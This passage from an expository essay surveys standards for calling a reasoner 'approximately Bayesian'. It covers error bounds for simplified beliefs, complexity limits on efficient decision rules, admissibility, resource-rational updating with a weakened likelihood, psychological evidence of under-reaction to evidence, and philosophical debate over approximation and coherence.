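One could instead bound the loss without looking at the payoffs in detail, using only the error in the beliefs. McAllester and Singh (1999), in *Approximate Planning for Factored POMDPs using Belief State Simplification*, did this for agents that simplify their beliefs as the Boyen–Koller filter does. Their agent plans by simulating possible sequences of actions and observations. Let *R* be the largest reward available at one step, *β* the discount factor (a reward *t* steps ahead counts *β*^*t* as much as one now), *γ* the mixing rate, and *ε* the most that one simplification adds to the KL divergence from the exact belief. They prove that the expected loss in future rewards, at any time, is at most

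$$\delta+\frac{3R}{(1-\beta)^2}\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\gamma}}$$

where *δ* is the loss from imperfect planning. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality. One factor of 1/(1 − *β*) reflects the size of the total future reward, and the other appears because errors in predicting observations recur at every step.

The bound is very loose. With *γ* = 0.2, *ε* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.9, the second term is about 95*R*, but the agent can never earn more than 10*R* in total. To guarantee a loss of at most *R*, each simplification could add only about a millionth of a nat. If the world does not mix, McAllester and Singh's bound also grows linearly with time. Poupart and Boutilier doubted that such bounds would be useful in practice, because they assume that every belief error does the most damage possible.

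A more flexible approach does not require the agent to have beliefs about hidden states. *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea of an information state, a summary of the history that is sufficient to compute the expected reward of each action and to predict the summary's own next value. An agent that plans with an information state can do as well as one that remembers the whole history.

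The belief state is one such summary, but Sinha and Mahajan (2024) note in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* that some problems have simpler ones. For parts 1 and 2 in the factory, the two separate fault probabilities are enough. If rewards depend only on the latest action, a constant is enough, even if the observations contain complicated patterns. Subramanian and colleagues give a second definition, in which the agent can update the summary step by step and use it to predict the next observation instead of the next summary. Such a summary contains everything about the past that matters for prediction, so a constant is usually not enough.

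An approximate information state satisfies the first definition with small errors. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and *R*, the summary's predicted reward is always within *e* of the exact one, and its prediction of the next summary is always within a total variation distance of *d*. The estimated value of an action is then wrong by at most *e* now, plus *βdR*/(1 − *β*) for the wrong prediction, plus *β* times whatever error the next step's estimate has. Adding this up over all future steps gives a maximum error of

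$$\frac{1}{1-\beta}\left(e+\frac{\beta\,d\,R}{1-\beta}\right)$$

The loss from acting on these estimates is at most twice the bound on their error, because the agent may overrate its chosen plan and underrate the best one. With *β* = 0.9, *e* = 0.001*R* and *d* = 0.0001, the loss is at most 0.038*R*, less than 0.4% of the largest possible total reward.

This guarantee requires small errors after every history, so it is as demanding as worst-history closeness if a large reward depends on something like the rare coin. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves a similar bound for agents that track only what is possible and guard against the worst case, so good decisions can come from a summary that contains no probabilities.

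A summary that falls short of an information state can change which kind of behaviour is best. Sinha and Mahajan give examples in which an agent with such a summary does better by choosing at random or by following different rules at different times. An agent that remembers everything never gains from choosing at random. A bounded agent should therefore not be required to copy every choice it would make using the exact filter, since it may do better by behaving differently.

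### How much an efficient rule can guarantee

Liu proved that choosing the best action after every signal is intractable unless one action is best in every state. Liu also asked how much of the best possible payoff an efficient agent can guarantee. The decision problem is fixed and may be tiny. Only the signal generator varies, which is a circuit that takes the state and some random bits and outputs a signal. The agent sees the signal and the circuit's description and must choose an action in polynomial time. It can easily simulate the generator, but it is not given the probability of each signal in each state.

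Suppose states A and B are equally likely, and an agent bets on one of them, earning 1 if it is right and 0.25 if it is wrong. An agent that always bets on A gets at least 25% of the best payoff after every signal, and earns 0.625 on average. Since nobody can earn more than 1, this is at least 62.5% of the best average payoff. Liu's theorems imply that no efficient rule without randomness can improve on either guarantee for all signal generators.

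The argument for the 25% limit uses a rule with a better guarantee to find a solution to a logical formula, if one exists:

1. Set the formula's first variable to false and then to true. This gives two shorter formulas, and the original has a solution exactly when at least one of them does.
2. Build a generator that picks a random assignment for the remaining variables. In state A it turns on a light if the assignment satisfies the first formula, and in state B if it satisfies the second.
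3. Ask the rule which state to bet on when the light is on. If only the first formula has a solution, the light proves that the state is A, and a bet on B would earn just 25% of the best payoff. The rule must therefore bet on A. By the same reasoning, it bets on B if only the second has a solution.
4. Keep the formula that corresponds to the bet and repeat with the next variable. Once all the variables have values, check whether they satisfy the original formula.

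For a formula with 100 variables, this takes 100 bets and one check. A rule that guaranteed even 26% after every signal would therefore solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. The guarantee has to hold whenever the light comes on, even if that is extremely unlikely, as with the rare coin.

Judging the rule by its average payoff removes this difficulty, since very unlikely signals hardly affect the average, but it introduces another. Suppose the signal is the name of the state, encrypted with a public key, and the generator's description includes this key but not the private one. Each signal comes from only one of the two states, so an exact Bayesian would always earn 1. If the encryption is secure, an efficient agent can do no better than guess, and earns about 0.625.

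Liu's proof for average payoffs is more general. It concerns two generators whose outputs either almost never coincide or have almost the same distribution. The signal comes from the first generator in state A and from the second in state B. If their outputs almost never coincide, a rule that guarantees 70% of the best average payoff must earn about 0.7. If the distributions are almost the same, no rule can earn much more than 0.625. Simulating the rule about a thousand times would usually show which case holds.

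Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can answer this question in general. The question is among the hardest in a class called SZK, and they formally assume that SZK contains problems outside BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Liu notes that this assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, but that the security of several encryption systems depends on it.

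The table gives the limits for the betting example.

| Guarantee | Most an efficient rule can promise | Assumption | If few signals are possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best action after every signal | Impossible | P ≠ PP | Still impossible |
| A share of the best payoff after every signal, without randomness | 25% | P ≠ NP | Still 25% |
| A share of the best payoff after every signal, averaged over the rule's coin tosses | 62.5% | RP ≠ NP, a version of P ≠ NP for randomised algorithms | Still 62.5% |
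| A share of the best average payoff, without randomness | 62.5% | BPP ≠ SZK | Open question |
| A share of the best average payoff, with high probability over the rule's coin tosses | 62.5% | BPP ≠ SZK | Any fixed share below 100% |

An agent can reach each of these percentages without looking at the signal, by always betting on the same state or by tossing a coin. So if the generator is unrestricted, an efficient agent can guarantee no more by processing the signal than by ignoring it.

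The restriction that helps is requiring the number of possible signals to grow at most polynomially with the size of the generator's description. The agent can then simulate the generator many times in each state, count how often each signal appears, treat these frequencies as the true likelihoods, and choose the action that looks best. In the betting example with 100 possible signals, about 76,000 simulations per state are enough for a 99% chance of earning at least 95% of the best average payoff. Guarantees that hold for every signal remain intractable even with two signals, because one may be too rare to appear in any simulation.

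An agent that filters a sequence can treat its whole history as the signal. If each observation is an alarm or a silence, ten observations give 1,024 possible histories, and Liu's formula requires about 730,000 simulations per state. A hundred observations give about 10^30 possible histories, which is too many to count by simulation.

These are worst-case results, as Liu stresses, and many generators are easy to interpret.

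### Most sensible rules suit some prior

So far the prior has been fixed. If an observer may choose the prior after seeing how an agent behaves, the standard rules out almost nothing, because of the complete class theorem. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some state. Abraham Wald showed in the 1940s that admissible rules and Bayesian rules are closely related. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) reviews later work. If there are finitely many states, every admissible rule is the best choice for some prior.

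The engineer who sees one observation has four deterministic rules to choose from. As before, a repair costs 3 and running a faulty machine costs 10.

| Rule | Expected cost if the machine is faulty | Expected cost if it is sound | Prior probabilities of a fault for which the rule is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always repair | 3 | 3 | Above 0.632 |
| Repair after an alarm | 4.4 | 0.6 | Between 0.097 and 0.632 |
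| Never repair | 10 | 0 | Below 0.097 |
| Repair after a silence | 8.6 | 2.4 | None |

Only the last rule fails, because repairing after an alarm costs less in both states. Two of the three rules that pass ignore the alarm. If the observer may also choose how likely an alarm is in each state, even the last rule is Bayesian, because the observer can assume that the alarm tends to sound when nothing is wrong.

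We can plot each rule as a point whose coordinates are its losses in the two states. Choosing between rules at random fills in the area between the points. An admissible rule lies on the lower left edge of this area, so we can draw a straight line through its point with no part of the area below the line. The slope of the line gives the prior odds for which the rule is best.

With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions, and an admissible rule may be only a limit of Bayesian rules. Suppose a scientist estimates an unknown quantity from one measurement whose error is Gaussian with variance 1, and the penalty is the squared error of the estimate. Reporting the measurement itself is admissible but not Bayesian for any prior. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the Bayesian estimate is half the measurement if the prior variance is 1, and 0.99 times the measurement if it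 is 99. The estimate approaches the measurement as the prior variance grows. Duanmu and Roy restore the exact link between admissible and Bayesian rules by allowing priors with infinitely small and infinitely large quantities.

Ryabko shows that for any predictor, some Bayesian mixture over a class of data sources can match its long-run average log loss on every source in the class. But if no predictor can bring its average error to zero on every source, no predictor is admissible, because mixing a predictor equally with a source on which it does badly always improves it. The mixture predicts that source almost perfectly and loses at most one bit in total on the others, which makes no difference to a long-run average.

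The theorem leaves out computation, so it does not show that any agent worth taking seriously is Bayesian. Duanmu and Roy write that one should discard a dominated rule "computational issues notwithstanding", but a bounded agent may be unable to compute the rule that dominates it. In the encrypted bet, decrypting the signal earns 1 in both states, so it dominates every rule that ever makes a mistake. If the encryption is secure, every efficient rule sometimes makes a mistake, so none is admissible, and admissibility is too strict a standard for bounded agents in that world. Requiring only that a rule be Bayesian for some prior is too lenient there, because always betting on A meets that standard for an agent who is certain of A from the start.

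### Changing the payoffs

Even with a fixed prior, what counts as a good enough decision depends on the payoffs. If a wrong bet earns 0.5 instead of 0.25, the limits of 25% and 62.5% become 50% and 75%. If it earns 0.9, even an agent that ignores every signal meets a standard of 95% of the best average payoff.

The percentages can change even if the agent's preferences do not. Adding 1 to every payoff in the original bet changes no decision but raises the limits to 62.5% and 81.25%. A better measure is the share of the possible improvement over the no-signal payoff that the agent achieves. An agent that ignores the signal then scores zero, whatever constant one adds to the payoffs. Liu's argument for average payoffs also applies to this measure, and shows that an efficient agent cannot guarantee any fixed share above zero for all signal generators.

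The decision standard becomes the predictive one when payoffs are logarithmic. Suppose the agent's action is to announce a forecast for the next observation, and its payoff is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, which is minus its log loss. The expected payoff lost at each step by announcing *q* instead of the exact forecast *p* is then the KL divergence between them, and the sum of these losses over a sequence is the expected cumulative regret. The complete class theorem has a counterpart for this kind of problem. *Admissible predictive density estimation* (2008) proves that, in its setting, every admissible forecasting rule is a limit of Bayesian ones.

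The logarithmic payoff also has an interpretation in terms of simple bets. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the alarm sounds, and the agent buys it whenever its forecast is above the price *c*. After a first alarm, the exact forecast is 0.644. An agent that always forecasts 0.5 makes the right choice at a price of 0.4 or 0.7, but at 0.55 it declines a ticket with an expected profit of 0.094. It makes mistakes only at prices between the two forecasts. For a true probability *p* and a forecast *q* below it, adding up the losses over all such prices, with weight 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), gives

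$$\int_q^p\frac{p-c}{c(1-c)}\,dc=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

which is the KL divergence in nats. KL divergence is therefore a reasonable measure for an agent that may face bets at any price, with extra weight on prices near 0 and 1. An agent with one particular decision to make can ignore most of these bets, which is why Poupart and Boutilier's factory could afford a large divergence for parts 1 and 2.

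Payoffs can also make the decision standard stricter than the predictive one. In the recall of machines with even serial numbers, for example, an agent with perfect forecasts can still choose badly.

Good choices under fixed payoffs are weak evidence that an agent updates beliefs. In the repair problem, they show only whether the agent's belief, if it has one, is above or below 0.3, and a switch wired to the alarm would make the same choices. An observer can learn much more by changing the payoffs. Offering the ticket at 99 prices, from 0.01 to 0.99, locates the agent's forecast to within 0.01. An agent that stores a forecast only has to compare it with each price, whereas a table that lists the best action for each history would need new entries for each price.

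## Closeness of procedure and the best use of limited computation

Offering an agent bets at many prices can show that it stores a forecast, but not how it arrived at that forecast. Researchers who call an agent approximately Bayesian are often describing its procedure. Some mean that the agent runs an algorithm that would reach the exact posterior given enough time. Others mean that the agent gets as close to the exact posterior as is worthwhile given its limited computing power.

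### Convergence in the limit

Many inference algorithms estimate beliefs from random samples and become more accurate with more samples. Suppose the exact belief that a machine is faulty is 0.8, and an agent estimates it by sampling possible conditions of the machine from the exact belief state and calculating the fraction that are faulty. The typical error is about 0.004 with 10,000 samples and about 0.18 with five. With one sample, the estimate is always 0 or 1, and the average error is 0.32, which is larger than the error of 0.3 from always answering one half.

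Convergence in the limit does not constrain what an agent does within a fixed computational budget. An agent could follow any rule for answering questions, however bad, for the first trillion steps of a computation and then switch to the exact filter. This procedure converges to the exact posterior, but an agent that never runs more than a trillion steps on a question will only ever use the bad rule. For example, an agent could forecast one half for every bit of a pseudorandom generator's output until it had tried all 2^256 seeds. This procedure also converges, but trying that many seeds is infeasible, so in practice the agent would always forecast one half.

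A guarantee about speed is more informative than one about what happens with unlimited time. *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) cites one for problems that are irregular only inside a region of radius *R*. To get within a total variation distance Δ of the target, sampling methods need a number of steps proportional to *R*/Δ, while optimisation methods need (1/Δ)^*R*. With *R* = 10 and Δ = 0.1, that is 100 steps against ten billion, ignoring constants. But a guarantee that applies to the number of steps the agent can actually take is a standard of closeness between belief states, and what the agent would do with unlimited time no longer matters.

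Convergence can also be a poor guide to performance. The psychologist John Anderson modelled how people use categories to predict a hidden feature of a new object. His ideal reasoner averages over every way of grouping the objects seen so far. Ten objects can be grouped in 115,975 ways, so Anderson proposed a shortcut that keeps a single grouping and adds each new object to it in the most probable way. Adam Sanborn and colleagues later replaced the shortcut with a particle filter, which they considered more rational because it converges to the ideal answer as the number of particles grows.

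In *Toward Boundedly Rational Analysis*, Icard (2014) objected that neither argument shows why an agent would do well to use the algorithm. He compared the two in simulations, along with a simple agent that guessed randomly about unfamiliar objects and otherwise chose the most frequent outcome. Each correct prediction earned 1.

| Agent | 3 objects with 3 features | 8 objects with 5 features | 30 objects with 3 features |
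|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting | 0.561 | 0.555 | 0.654 |
| Anderson's shortcut | 0.601 | 0.626 | 0.656 |
| Particle filter, 1 particle | 0.573 | 0.603 | 0.625 |
| Particle filter, 5 particles | 0.606 | 0.626 | 0.642 |
| Particle filter, 10 particles | 0.608 | 0.640 | 0.662 |

After 30 objects, both the shortcut and simple counting beat the particle filter with five particles, although neither converges to the ideal answer. But the one-particle filter beat the shortcut when Icard changed how readily objects group together. If the first few objects suggest a misleading grouping, the shortcut can get stuck with that grouping, while a particle filter has some chance of escaping it.

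### Counting the cost of computation

Icard's alternative is to judge the program that an agent runs by its results minus its costs:

$$V(\pi)=U(\pi)-C(\pi)$$

Here *U*(π) is the average payoff from program π's behaviour, and *C*(π) is the average cost of running it. An agent makes the best use of limited computation if no available program has a higher value than the one it runs. In *Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis*, Icard (2018) proposes asking under what broad conditions an approximately Bayesian agent would be rational in a sense suited to limited agents. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) present the rational use of limited resources as a unifying principle for models of the mind.

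The best program need not resemble Bayesian inference. In the repair problem, responding to the alarm saves the engineer 0.5 on average compared with always repairing the machine. If checking and interpreting the alarm costs more than that, the better program always repairs the machine without checking the alarm.

Drawing very few samples can also be worthwhile. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for correctly guessing the machine's condition, and the exact probability of one of the two conditions is 0.8. If the agent goes by one sample, it is right 68% of the time. Going by the majority of three raises this to 74%, and using the exact belief would raise it to 80%. If each sample reduces the agent's reward by between 0.03 and 0.18, drawing one is best. Edward Vul and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind, but Icard points out that their analysis compares samplers only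 with other samplers, so a different sort of algorithm might do better.

He gives an example in which an agent faces many different decisions and the cost of a sample varies, averaging 1.5. Over 100,000 simulated decisions, the best agents with a fixed number of samples drew two or three each time and earned 67.4 on average. An agent that first looked at the cost and then drew between one and 15 samples earned 68.5, after subtracting a charge for deciding how many to draw.

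In a stable world, an agent may gain nothing by keeping beliefs. Suppose it has to estimate a Gaussian quantity from one reading with Gaussian noise. The Bayesian estimate is a fixed number plus a fixed multiple of the reading. An agent that learned these two numbers by trial and error became indistinguishable from the exact Bayesian after about 100,000 trials, without separately representing a prior or the noise. Icard suggests that approximately Bayesian calculation becomes worth the effort when the agent has few chances to practise or does not know which problems it will face.

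### A weaker response to evidence

Zhu and colleagues derive a specific rule from the idea of costly updating. They assume that an agent wants its new belief *q* to be close to the exact posterior *b*⁺, but pays a cost for moving away from its old belief *b*. It therefore chooses *q* to minimise

$$D(q\,\|\,b^{+})+\lambda\,D(q\,\|\,b)$$

where λ is the price of moving by one unit. Writing out the two divergences and combining the logarithms turns this into

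$$(1+\lambda)\sum_h q(h)\ln\frac{q(h)}{b^{+}(h)^{1/(1+\lambda)}\,b(h)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}}$$

Apart from a constant, this is a KL divergence, which is smallest when *q* is proportional to the denominator. The exact posterior is itself proportional to the likelihood times the old belief, so the powers of *b*(*h*) add up to one:

$$q(h)\propto P(o\mid h)^{1/(1+\lambda)}\,b(h)$$

This is Bayes' rule with a weakened likelihood. The update is exact when λ = 0, and the agent's beliefs change less as λ grows.

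In the machine example, the exact update after an alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by four, which raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.8. With λ = 1, the agent uses the square root of each likelihood, so the odds only double and the belief rises to 0.667. The quantity the agent minimises is 0.11 nats at this belief, compared with 0.19 for the full update and 0.22 for staying at 0.5.

*The Bayesian brain*, a textbook chapter, explains that the same rule follows from a limit on how far beliefs can move on average. In this version, λ falls as the agent's capacity rises. The chapter also stresses that the derivation assumes nothing about the agent's algorithm beyond this limit.

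The rule depends heavily on measuring cost by KL divergence. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, reviews several justifications for this measure, mostly for agents that move from a default way of acting to a better one. One comes from physics. Halving the volume of a box that holds a single gas atom takes a minimum amount of work and also halves the number of places where the atom could be. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun extend this link between work and uncertainty to choices. Another justification starts from axioms, such as that the cost of a change should be the same whether the agent makes it all at once or in stages. Icard calls it a bold hypothesis that the costs in a real brain or computer are proportional to KL divergence.

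As a claim about how much computation an update takes, the hypothesis fails in the world with the fair coin and the logical formula. When the light comes on, the exact belief moves by at most 0.69 nats, but finding the new probability of heads requires counting the formula's solutions. Reading a gauge that shows which of two equally likely conditions a machine is in also moves the belief by 0.69 nats, but takes almost no computation. KL divergence measures how far a belief moves, which can have little to do with how much computation it takes to find the new belief.

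In that world, the weakened update is identical to the exact one. Given the hidden assignment and the coin, the light has probability 1 or 0, and raising either number to a positive power leaves it unchanged. So if P ≠ NP, no bounded agent can compute the weakened update in general.

### How people respond to evidence

Psychologists have tested people's updating with bags of coloured chips since the 1960s. In a typical experiment, one bag contains mostly red chips and the other mostly blue ones. The experimenter picks a bag at random, draws chips from it, and asks how likely it is that they come from the mostly red bag. Researchers then fit the equation

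$$\text{log posterior odds}=\alpha\times\text{log likelihood ratio}+\beta\times\text{log prior odds}$$

For an exact Bayesian, α and β are both 1. The weakened update gives α = 1/(1 + λ) and leaves β at 1.

Zhu and colleagues used data that the economist Daniel Benjamin had collected from earlier experiments. They averaged the published results of several papers and found an α of 0.47 and a β of 0.90. They also fitted the equation themselves to 127 observations from four papers, and found 0.33 and 0.95. With these values of α, an alarm would raise someone's belief in a fault from 0.5 to about 0.66 or 0.61 instead of 0.8. On average, people respond much too weakly to evidence in these tasks.

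The evidence for the predicted β of 1 is less clear. The 95% confidence interval is 0.88 to 0.91 in the first analysis, which excludes 1, and 0.90 to 1.00 in the second. Zhu and colleagues reasonably describe people's use of the prior as almost unbiased, but strictly read, the theory allows no discount on the prior.

Weak updating also has other explanations. An agent with λ = 1 has the same beliefs as an exact Bayesian who thinks the alarm sounds with probability 2/3 if the machine is faulty and 1/3 if it is not. Someone who distrusts the alarm, or the experimenter's description of the bags, might therefore respond weakly even with unlimited computation. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers attributed the effect to doubts about the likelihoods, misperceived likelihoods or difficulty in combining information.

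Stronger evidence helps to distinguish a penalty on changing beliefs from a fixed capacity for changing them. Suppose the usual alarm raises someone's belief that a machine is faulty from 0.5 to 0.667, and the engineer then installs a better alarm that sounds with probability 0.9 on a faulty machine and 0.1 on a sound one. If the penalty λ stays at 1, the new alarm should raise the belief from 0.5 to 0.75. If the person instead has a fixed capacity, the belief should again rise to 0.667, and α would fall from 0.5 to 0.32. In the experiments, α falls as the evidence gets stronger, and Zhu and colleagues reproduce the pattern by holding this capacity fixed.

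### Whether costs can explain anything

Choosing the penalty for computation, *C*, after seeing the behaviour is like being free to choose a prior. Any program makes the best use of limited computation, whatever it does, if *C* is zero for that program and enormous for all others. Resource-rational analysis therefore rules out nothing until someone fixes the penalties, the payoffs and the available programs.

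Zhu and colleagues' comparison of children and adults shows how this can weaken a test. Two earlier sets of experiments had found that older children give Bayesian answers more often than younger ones. To model this, Zhu and colleagues assumed that the cost of computation falls in equal steps from 1 for preschoolers to 0.1 for adults. Their model then matched the general trend, but this was to be expected because they did not measure the costs separately.

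Even if λ can be any value of zero or more, the weakened update excludes some behaviour, because the belief must move in the direction of the evidence and never further than Bayes' rule allows. Some perceptual judgements appear to break this rule. Larger objects tend to be heavier, yet people judge the smaller of two equally heavy objects to be heavier. According to *The Bayesian brain*, the way the brain encodes magnitudes causes some errors in the opposite direction from the prior. That may be correct, but it adds another assumption that researchers can adjust.

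The philosopher Jennifer Carr raises a similar problem for theories of what limited thinkers ought to believe. Limited memory seems to excuse a bad judgement, while a habit of overoptimism does not, and she doubts that any principle determines which limits count. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, answers that the limits that count are those of a thinker's cognitive architecture, which stays constant over time and across tasks. These include the capacity of working memory, but not a particular lapse such as having forgotten a partner's birthday.

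This discipline is also useful for scientific models. If λ reflects a person's architecture, researchers can estimate it from one task and use it to predict the person's behaviour in another. α declines as evidence gets stronger, which already counts against a constant λ. A model with constant capacity fits that pattern better, but it would need to predict the results of new tasks to be convincing.

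### Can a mind approximate a calculation it never performs?

Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, argues that Bayesian models cannot show that people are epistemically rational, because the models rely on approximations. His main example is a model of how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. Peter Battaglia and colleagues proposed that people mentally run a rough physical simulation a few times, and estimated that three to seven runs would fit the data. In a later experiment on intuitive physics, people sometimes judged a combination of two events to be more probable than one of the events alone. Other researchers suggested that this happens because people simulate only part of the scene. Levy argues that even if this explanation is right, the judgement still violates the laws of probability.

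Levy suggests that we usually call something an "approximation" when someone deliberately accepts a less than correct solution to save effort, when the method gets close to the correct answer (often as close as one likes) under known conditions, or both. A physicist who simulates the orbits of several planets meets both criteria. People who watch a tower of blocks usually meet neither, since they are not trying to save effort on a Bayesian calculation, and they run only a handful of simulations, far fewer than a physicist would accept. He concludes that modellers have taken a description of their algorithm from engineering and applied it to the mind, which "simply works as it does".

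The argument is strong against anyone who relies on convergence in the limit, but weaker against a claim of measured closeness. If a person's judgements are within 0.05 of the exact posterior across a specified range of problems, they are close to it whether or not the person is trying to save effort. Levy's second condition allows for this, so the disagreement is partly about evidence. With five samples, the typical error of 0.18 is not small.

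In *Approximating Bayes?*, Levy (2025) asks what it means in general to approximate one computation by executing another. He considers three interpretations and finds problems with each. He argues that these problems threaten the top-down method, in which researchers first work out the ideal solution to a problem and then look for mechanisms that approximate it. If almost any mechanism can count as an approximation, the ideal solution does little to narrow the search.

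Levy also objects to replacing the ideal of exact updating with the best use of limited resources, because he thinks this changes the question. Bayesian rationality, in his sense, concerns what to believe given the evidence, while resource rationality concerns how to use one's means to achieve a goal. The example of the engineer who repairs every machine without looking at the alarm supports his objection, since that policy can be the best use of limited computation even though it does not respond to the evidence.

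Thorstad would reply that we can't be required to reason beyond our abilities, just as we can't be required to lift a five-ton boulder. He argues that a simple rule is often rational to use, even if the resulting beliefs sometimes violate the laws of probability. He also suggests that limits on computation provide the best defence of the claim that Bayesian norms apply to people like us. This is a reasonable view of rationality, but it supports Levy on the narrower question. If a thinker can be fully rational while violating the laws of probability, then showing that someone is rational given their limits does not show that their beliefs are close to a Bayesian's.

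Rescorla, a realist, argues that if a Bayesian model successfully explains some mental activity, we have good reason to believe that it describes actual mental states and processes with at least approximate accuracy. On this view, "approximately Bayesian" describes what happens in the mind, and the successful model determines what the phrase means. Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, reply that such realism is unwarranted because Bayesian models are not simpler, more unifying or more rational than their rivals.

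How strongly a model's success supports a realist reading of it depends on what the model assumes. Zhu and colleagues' theory covers sampling, optimisation, neural networks and simple heuristics, as long as more computation produces larger changes in belief, and they regard this generality as an advantage. But because the theory is so general, an estimated α of 0.47 gives no reason to prefer one of these mechanisms to another. If a model correctly predicted how judgements change when someone has time for only half as many samples, that would be better evidence of a particular process.

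### Why it helps to be closer to the ideal

An agent that cannot be exact might still ask whether getting closer is worthwhile. Thorstad credits Julia Staffel and Glauber De Bona with the view that limited thinkers should be as coherent as possible. Beliefs are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, and one way to measure incoherence is by the distance to the nearest coherent beliefs.

Suppose an agent gives probability 0.8 to the machine being faulty and 0.4 to it being sound. These should add up to 1, and the nearest coherent beliefs are 0.7 and 0.3. A bookmaker can sell the agent a ticket on each condition for a total of 1.2. Only one ticket will pay out, and it pays 1, so the agent is certain to lose 0.2. The table shows this sure loss and the agent's inaccuracy, which is the sum of the squared differences between its two probabilities and the truth.

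| Beliefs in faulty and sound | Sure loss | Inaccuracy if faulty | Inaccuracy if sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| 0.75 and 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.185 | 0.985 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.980 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.320 | 0.720 |

Moving straight towards the nearest coherent beliefs lowers the sure loss and improves accuracy at every stage, whatever the machine's condition. This holds in general for squared error because the coherent beliefs form a convex set, and moving straight towards the nearest point of a convex set brings the agent closer to every point in it, including the truth.

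Other ways of becoming coherent can make the agent less accurate. If it lowers its belief in a fault to 0.6 and leaves its belief in no fault at 0.4, no bookmaker can exploit it. But if the machine is faulty, the agent's inaccuracy rises from 0.2 to 0.32. If the exact belief in a fault is 0.8, the agent's expected inaccuracy rises from 0.36 to 0.40.

Weak updating can also cost an agent money. Suppose an agent initially thinks that an alarm would make the probability of a machine fault 0.8, but moves only to 0.667 when the alarm sounds. A bookmaker who knows this sells the agent a ticket for 0.8 that pays 1 if the machine is faulty and is refunded if there is no alarm. If the alarm sounds, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 0.667, and the agent loses 0.133. The bookmaker can make the loss certain by adding a bet at even odds, in which the agent wins 0.067 if the alarm sounds and loses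 0.067 if it doesn't. The agent then loses 0.067 either way. With λ = 0.5 instead of 1, the agent moves to 0.716 and its sure loss is only 0.042. In this example, the loss is proportional to the distance between the agent's belief and the exact posterior.

Coherence alone does not make an agent accurate. An agent that always assigns a probability of one half to a fault can be coherent, but it learns nothing from the alarm.
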